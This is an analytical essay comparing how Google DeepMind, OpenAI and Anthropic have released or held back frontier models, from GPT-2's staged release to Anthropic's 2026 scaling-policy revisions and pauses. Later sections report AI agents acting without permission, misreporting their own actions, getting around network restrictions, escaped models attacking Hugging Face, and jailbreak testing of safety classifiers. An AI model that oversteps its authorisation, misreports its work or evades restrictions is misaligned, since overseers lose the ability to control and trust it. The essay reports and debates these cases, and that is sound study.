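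Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, news outlets reported that Google employees had asked at a company meeting whether Google was missing its chance. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". 9to5Google (2022) reported that he acknowledged chatbots met a need people seemed to have before he turned to their problems. Gizmodo reported that Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were both worried about damage to the brand.

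Protecting the company's reputation is a different reason from Hassabis's, though it led to the same decision. A company protecting its name has good reason to hold back a system that gives false answers in public, but less reason to worry about harm that nobody can trace back to it. Its incentives also change once customers start to prefer a rival's flawed product. Some people suspected that Google was also protecting its search engine. Hassabis told Axios that the decision was a matter of "being responsible". Dean's remarks are probably better evidence of Google's motives, since he was explaining the decision to his own staff.

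Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, fits Hassabis's argument better. DeepMind published its research on 22 September 2022. The researchers wrote 23 rules for the system, such as not pretending to be human. They trained it partly on people's preferences between answers and partly on conversations in which people tried to trick it into breaking a rule. Sparrow could also search the web and show the evidence for an answer. People who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. When it answered factual questions with evidence, the evidence supported the answer 78 per cent of the time. Even when Sparrow followed every rule, its answers as a whole could still be biased.

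DeepMind (2022) called Sparrow "a research model and proof of concept", and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on it, told VentureBeat that it was not ready to deploy. TIME reported in January 2023 that Hassabis was considering a "private beta" that year. He said DeepMind was still working on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public, and by the end of 2023 Google had released Bard and Gemini instead.

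### Losing the first move

ChatGPT caught Google "flat-footed", in the words of another TIME article, and in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI team, Google Brain, under Hassabis. Google's caution had not kept chatbots from the public, because OpenAI had released one. Google may also have lost some researchers because of its caution. Noam Shazeer, who had helped build LaMDA, left in 2021 after Google declined to release his chatbot, and co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

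Hassabis told Mint that winning means helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely, so he does not measure success by who releases first. Google's delay also did less lasting damage than many people expected, and Fortune wrote of Google's "AI surge in 2025". But Google had the money and data centres to recover, which a smaller lab might not have had.

The episode shows how little one company can achieve by waiting alone. It doesn't count against companies waiting together, which may be why Hassabis talks about CERN and not about company policy. But it leaves open what a careful lab should do when no institution like that exists for AI. His own answer has been to compete while trying to be responsible. In August 2026 he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, to concentrate on long-term strategy and scientific work, as ETV Bharat's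 *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) reports.

### The uses that researchers missed

Hassabis admits the labs misjudged their own chatbots. He told Abram that people who build a system are so aware of its flaws that they don't realise others will find it useful. ChatGPT often made things up, but people still used it to summarise documents and brainstorm. In March 2023 he was still telling Axios that such systems were "somewhat toy demonstrations". He believes ChatGPT's popularity surprised OpenAI as well.

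This objection is more serious than losing the chance to move first, because it concerns what researchers can learn in a lab. DeepMind could count how often Sparrow broke rules or gave unsupported answers because it knew to look for those failures. It could not measure Sparrow's value to a student or a small business in the same way, because nobody had thought of most of the uses. A lab that can measure harms better than benefits will tend to wait too long to release a system.

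A private trial, such as the one DeepMind considered for Sparrow, would have revealed some of those uses, though participants in such trials probably resemble the developers more than the public does. A stronger argument for waiting is that a lab that holds back a useful chatbot for too long can still release it a year later, but it may not be able to undo the harm from releasing a dangerous one.

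### Who chooses the problems

A lab that keeps its general system to itself and releases only narrow tools also chooses which tools to make. Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, told TIME that large corporations have to maximise shareholder value and do not focus on the climate crisis unless doing so is profitable. AlphaFold partly answers this concern, since its free predictions help researchers who work on malaria and Chagas disease, which attract little commercial money. But as Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* points out, AlphaFold owes much of its success to DeepMind's decision to publish its predictions for everyone. Hassabis's best example of what a careful lab can do is therefore also an example of open release, although DeepMind released protein predictions, not a system that could act on its own.

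Outsiders also have little power to hold a closed lab to its promises. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained its pledge never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Alphabet ended talks about giving DeepMind an independent legal structure in 2021, and by 2025 Google was selling DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had not compromised, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that capable models were now freely available. Even if he is right, the public had no say in the change. Governments could oversee a shared laboratory more easily if they could agree on what to allow.

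### What Hassabis grants to early release

Hassabis told Abram that the race had brought advantages, because AI has improved faster and the public can use systems perhaps only three to six months behind those in the labs. He thinks society is probably better off getting used to AI in small steps than meeting AGI all at once. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 he called AI agents a "practice run" for AGI.

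He also told Abram that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have stress-tested them, however good the in-house tests are. If that is true, no lab can fully understand a system before releasing it. A more modest rule would be to wait until any remaining surprises are likely to be ones the developer can fix. ChatGPT could probably have met that standard in 2022 or soon afterwards, but a model that can break into well-defended computers would be much harder to release under that rule. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for the models of 2026 than for ChatGPT, whose release set off the race. Hassabis could reply that the race was itself a harm, and no laboratory test of ChatGPT would have revealed it.

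## The case for releasing early and in steps

Hassabis came to accept early release because the race left him little choice, whereas OpenAI defends it as the safer policy and calls it iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually stronger models, watches what people do with each one and uses what it learns to make the next one safer. OpenAI agrees with Hassabis that nobody can fully understand a general system inside a lab, so it thinks outsiders should start using these systems while they are still weak enough that mistakes do little harm.

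### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI set out the reasoning most fully in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued that a company that kept its models private until it had built AGI would have one chance to get the safeguards and rules right. It also wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, so it preferred to deploy less powerful versions first and adjust as it went.

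OpenAI's best evidence that it could not have planned for everything before release comes from GPT-3. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation. It then caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study found that the limit made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the bigger danger. Standard academic tests helped little because many used multiple-choice questions and few resembled what customers typed.

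For most of that period, though, OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 and reviewed customers' applications before they went live. This is good evidence for giving a limited group of outsiders early access, but weaker evidence for opening a model to everyone at once.

OpenAI also expects releasing models in small steps to help people outside the company. Lawmakers, schools and employers can try a model, see what it gets wrong and adjust before a stronger one arrives. They can work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

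That last condition does not hold forever. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledged that it had been confident about safety in areas such as biology and cybersecurity because its models were not capable enough to cause severe harm, even without safeguards. It expected that to change soon. In the 2023 essay, OpenAI had said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but it didn't specify how anyone would know when that had happened.

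The argument also assumes that AI improves gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it used to picture AGI as a sudden moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. But if the next model is very different, experience with the current one may be a poor guide. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised this problem in an interview with Fortune (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future models would differ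 so little. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests his concern was justified.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was the first model OpenAI released in stages, although the company had not planned to at first. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the model in *Better language models and their implications*. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text for a page or more, but it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

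OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam, so it published only a much smaller version and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration of the withheld model. It knew that other researchers could build their own copy, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

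Many academics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish increasingly large versions. The sizes below are OpenAI's corrected figures; it first gave the two smallest as 117 million and 345 million parameters.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside |
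|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered the final release on the day.

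Between releases, four institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether people found GPT-2's writing credible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, 72 per cent of one group found its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked out some of the better samples. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist propaganda. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could recognise text from fine-tuned versions.

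OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but few had explicit plans and none seemed to have the skill to carry them out. They thought press coverage had caused most of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They found no working tools for misuse, but warned that they could not easily observe skilled criminals or state-backed groups, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

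By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show it was possible. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back their own larger models, which is some evidence that OpenAI's example influenced the field.

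In November, OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model and gave its reasons in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Participants in a Cornell study had rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one at 6.72 and the full one at 6.91, so the last step added little credibility. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and withholding the model would not stop a determined group from building its own. Researchers could also use the full model to improve detection, which remained a problem. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of GPT-2's text, and the company had said in August that a useful one would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Other groups had already released larger models, but OpenAI wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

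Nine months without serious misuse can't show whether the delay prevented harm or whether the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI's later view was closer to the second. In its 2025 statement, it said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it still expected AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, called this a rewriting of history. He wrote on X that nobody had based the decision on the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly, and that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

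The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the motive, since it discusses fake news and spam and does not mention a sudden leap to AGI. It gives weaker support to his claim about consistency, because it promised further discussion in six months but did not promise larger models. The plan for a staged release came three months after the announcement.

### The waiting list for GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each a different version of the model, and could not take back any of them. With GPT-3, it widened access to a model that stayed on its own servers. When OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, it admitted only approved customers and reviewed each application before it launched (OpenAI, 2020). Reviewers asked who would use the application, how freely those users could generate text and how the customer would deal with misuse. OpenAI could cut off anyone who used the API for harassment,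 spam or deception.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing the weights. It needed revenue for its research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and it could change or end access if a use proved harmful. When it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for access. OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list in November 2021 and credited progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better.

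For GPT-3, the safety and business arguments supported the same decision. An API with a growing list of customers gave OpenAI both evidence and income, so it is hard to tell from the release which mattered more to the company. OpenAI also admitted in 2022 that it had first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text out of the model's training data less thoroughly than it could have.

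### GPT-4 and the ChatGPT research preview

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it in March 2023. It spent the months in between testing the model, attacking it to find weaknesses and changing its behaviour. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. It also warned that later models might need more than six months of such work before release.

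On 30 November 2022, while GPT-4 was still in testing, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, as a "low-key research preview". Willison (2023) quotes an account of the launch in which many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. Others had bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that some staff had doubted it would succeed, because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica.

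OpenAI may also have hurried. According to a book review on the forum LessWrong, Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind, that a false rumour about Anthropic hastened the launch. If he is right, OpenAI set the date for fear that a competitor would launch first. That is the kind of behaviour OpenAI warned against three months later, in a 2023 essay that listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers of deployment.

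ChatGPT's launch fitted iterative deployment well in one respect, because the public could use a weaker chatbot several months before GPT-4 arrived, and schools and companies began to debate rules for it. But OpenAI describes its steps as increases in capability, and ChatGPT mainly increased access. Developers had already been able to use GPT-3 models without a waiting list for a year. The free chatbot drew a million users in less than a week, and nobody at OpenAI had planned a step of that size.

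### Astra, and the model that OpenAI held back

By September 2026 the stakes were no longer low. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, but at first limited its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI had written that it might limit a risky system to trusted users, deploy it only in constrained settings, or release things the AI had made instead of the AI itself.

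OpenAI's leaders did not present the release as routine. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that week that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, expected models' reasoning to become harder to monitor over time, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in which it tampered with software that others rely on. A company that learns from each model would hope for newer models to be less likely to do this.

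OpenAI tested the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, only internally. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s original report, adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported its own actions.

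Jain blamed part of the problem on a trade-off. Earlier models tended to give up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI calls laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra did so less. But an agent that keeps trying to get past obstacles will sometimes get past a deliberate restriction. A few days earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models after a different system got around its network restrictions. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the company planned to find out what had caused the decline and use the results in later versions of GPT-6.

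Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but warned against fixing the problem too narrowly. He said a developer can train a model to pass the tests that exposed a fault without removing its cause, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, less than two months later.

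OpenAI still releases models early, but it no longer treats release as the only way to learn. Its 2026 plan, *Built for broad benefit*, calls for an organisation that would let the world slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up.

### The public as test subject

A company that learns about a model's dangers by releasing it exposes people to those dangers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and that no other industry would be allowed to do this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, called its 2025 statement an excuse to "dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing.

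OpenAI replies that it does test its systems before release. But in its 2023 post on safety it wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. It therefore releases each system to a gradually widening group, monitors use through its own servers, and changes the safeguards as problems appear. On this view, a longer delay would only postpone the unforeseen problems until a stronger model is released.

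That answers Marcus better than it answers Chaudhry. Six months of work on GPT-4 is not dumping, and GPT-3's history supports the claim that some misuse is hard to foresee. But Chaudhry's complaint is also about permission. Other industries experiment on people too, but drug companies start with small groups of volunteers who know the risks, and a regulator decides whether the trial may continue. DeepMind asked StarCraft players to opt in before they met AlphaStar. People who sign up for ChatGPT accept its terms, though few of them would call it an experiment. Someone who receives a scam email written with a chatbot has not agreed to anything, and neither had New York City's schools, which banned ChatGPT after pupils began using it for homework.

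OpenAI has written that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in its development, and that early release brings more people into the discussion because they have tried the technology themselves. This is true, but they join the discussion after the company has decided to release it.

Better-designed steps would reduce the problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that outsiders audit a model during a staged release and that a neutral third party choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A neutral party could also pick a wider range of users than the developer would, though even a varied group would miss some uses. OpenAI itself chose the partners for GPT-2 and the trusted testers for Astra.

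Brundage worries about what happens when the evidence is unclear. He read the 2025 statement as shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping". The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against his view. OpenAI dropped a planned launch because of its own test results, before any customer had used the model and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

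## The case for releasing only when safeguards match capabilities

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing its test results. Anthropic wanted to decide in advance which results would stop a release and publish the rule so that outsiders could hold the company to it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic thinks a lab has to put powerful models on the market, mainly because a lab far behind the frontier can neither study the most dangerous systems nor influence the companies that build them.

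### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a new chatbot, Claude, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company had about 50 employees, and Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He feared that a release would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME judged that waiting had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine in 2024 that he suspected he had done the right thing, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

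Anthropic reports in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It writes that it had begun to release Claude by March 2023 because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk.

That condition was unrelated to safeguards. Once ChatGPT had launched, releasing Claude would no longer push the public frontier forward, but Claude itself was no safer than before. The rule is reasonable for a company worried about starting a race, but it lets the least cautious lab decide when everyone else may release.

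### Why a cautious lab wants to lead

In the same 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need frontier models. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems with near-human abilities. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback on answers using written principles, work only on large models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic admitted that this research could itself speed up dangerous technology, and called the trade-off a balancing act.

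These reasons justify building a frontier model, but not selling one. A lab can study a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did for months with the first Claude. The argument for selling is that it gives a company influence over its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and competition pushes its rivals to copy them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert the same pressure.

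Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks the influence is worth the acceleration. His view would be hard to test because nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic in it.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic turned the idea into rules in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of the kind that most frontier labs now have. Under the policy's "if-then" commitments, the company had to apply a stricter package of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a capability threshold.

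Each of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) requires deployment safeguards, meant to keep users from misusing the model, and security safeguards, meant to keep thieves from taking its weights. Under ASL-2, the level for ordinary models, Anthropic trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and protects the weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 security has to withstand sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers.

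The policy placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to use the stricter level unless it had established that a model was well below the threshold. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

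Anthropic hoped that the rules would force its own staff to finish safeguards on time and that other companies would adopt similar ones. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic expected to show governments the evidence and ask them to act. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would need, and it expected that some of the later safeguards would be more than any single company could put in place alone.

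Publishing such an incomplete policy was deliberate. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compared if-then commitments to an early version of a software product, which a company releases, finds flaws in and improves. Risk management as mature as the nuclear industry's could take decades to develop for AI. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, suggested that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour than about whether companies revise their frameworks and resolve the open questions.

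### Claude Opus 4

The policy had its first serious test in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. The ASL-3 threshold covers models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. Anthropic therefore released it under ASL-3 protections, reserving the right to relax them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

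Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and block a narrow class of information about these weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. It mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past the safeguards and extract a long series of steps towards a weapon. It did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

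Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the weights. For example, two people have to approve access to them. Another control limits how quickly data can leave Anthropic's secure systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy a whole model, and the company would have more chance to notice.

The policy changed how Opus 4 reached the public but apparently did not delay it. Anthropic had expected a model like this and began preparing the ASL-3 protections early, even though it had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Kaplan told TIME that the company did not want to affect customers and was trying to be prepared. As Anthropic intended, the threat of a blocked launch gave a company with more than $2 billion in annualised revenue a commercial reason to finish its safeguards. But the case didn't show whether Anthropic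 would hold back a model if the safeguards were late.

The rules also appeared open to change. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it had thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete objected that the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests the company had originally promised.

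### What the revisions removed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Some revisions strengthened outside checks, but the largest, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests at least every six months, previously every three; new meaning for the safety levels |
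| May 2025 | 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No commitment to pause; public goals in place of many firm commitments; regular risk reports |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.2 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, to request outside review of risk reports |

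Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry. The company would publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress. In return, it promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts would review the reports in some circumstances.

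Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Second, governments had not responded to the evidence as Anthropic had hoped. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for the higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described the strongest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

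The first of these problems affects every framework with thresholds, including OpenAI's. The third is a weaker reason for the change, because the original policy already required Anthropic to pause if it could not build adequate safeguards. Anthropic had decided not to bind itself to pausing alone. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it said it had rejected this option because it would defeat the purpose.

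Many people who had relied on the promise felt misled. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about following it only if other companies did the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other lab should make such a promise if Anthropic couldn't. Karnofsky's comparison with software is weaker here, because users of an early product expect its features to change, but a promise to stop is useful only if the company still keeps it when stopping would hurt its business.

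### One model, two versions

In June 2026 Anthropic tried to release a dangerous model without giving everyone its dangerous abilities. Since April it had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to a small group of organisations that defend software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released the next model of that class under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. The underlying model was the same, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

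When classifiers in Fable 5 detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. The same happened if someone appeared to be collecting answers in bulk to train a competing model (distillation). Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Project Glasswing members could use Mythos 5 with the hacking filters off. Anthropic also planned to let selected biologists use it with the biology and chemistry filters off but the hacking filters on.

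A fallback is more useful to customers than a refusal, and it makes a broad filter easier to tolerate. Anthropic set the filters so broadly that most biology and chemistry questions went to Opus 4.8, even though the company was advertising Mythos 5's skill at designing drugs. As a result, most scientists at first could not use the abilities that would have helped them most. Anthropic said it accepted this to release the model sooner and would narrow the filters later.

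The evidence on the filters was good but incomplete. In Anthropic's hacking tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so in a bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. To help catch them, it began retaining records of all use of these models for 30 days.

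Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In April Anthropic had said it hoped to release such abilities widely once safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, but it defined no threshold for meeting that condition. Anthropic set the condition itself and judged that it had met it. It then had to suspend access to both models temporarily because of a US export order.

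### The November 2026 pause

By the autumn, Amodei thought that building safeguards alongside new models was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of autonomous systems. He compared studying those dangers in such models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its successors and OpenAI's escaped models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

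On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

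Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that safety work could start as soon as Anthropic approved the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for capabilities research.

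Anthropic had therefore paused nine months after it deleted its promise to pause. This counts against the prediction that it would never let safety interfere with business, though the pause was voluntary and Anthropic could also choose to end it.

Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The company alone will decide when its filters are good enough, and it also decides which research counts as safety work and can skip the 14-day wait.

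Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the same report. A six-week delay is substantial compared with a lead of a few months, as Amodei says, but Anthropic took it while its models were improving faster than before.

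### Leading while asking for restraint

Mowshowitz accepts that the race to the top is real, but he argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race by racing to build the most capable AI itself. He thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low, so getting everyone to match them would not justify the extra speed. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place.

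Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, made a more specific case in October. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's nine charges, which include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the abandoned commitments in version 3.0. Calvin also cites a company remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's admission.

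Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or time. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, and that Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also listed biology filters so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic, support for California's AI safety law, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He admitted Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better.

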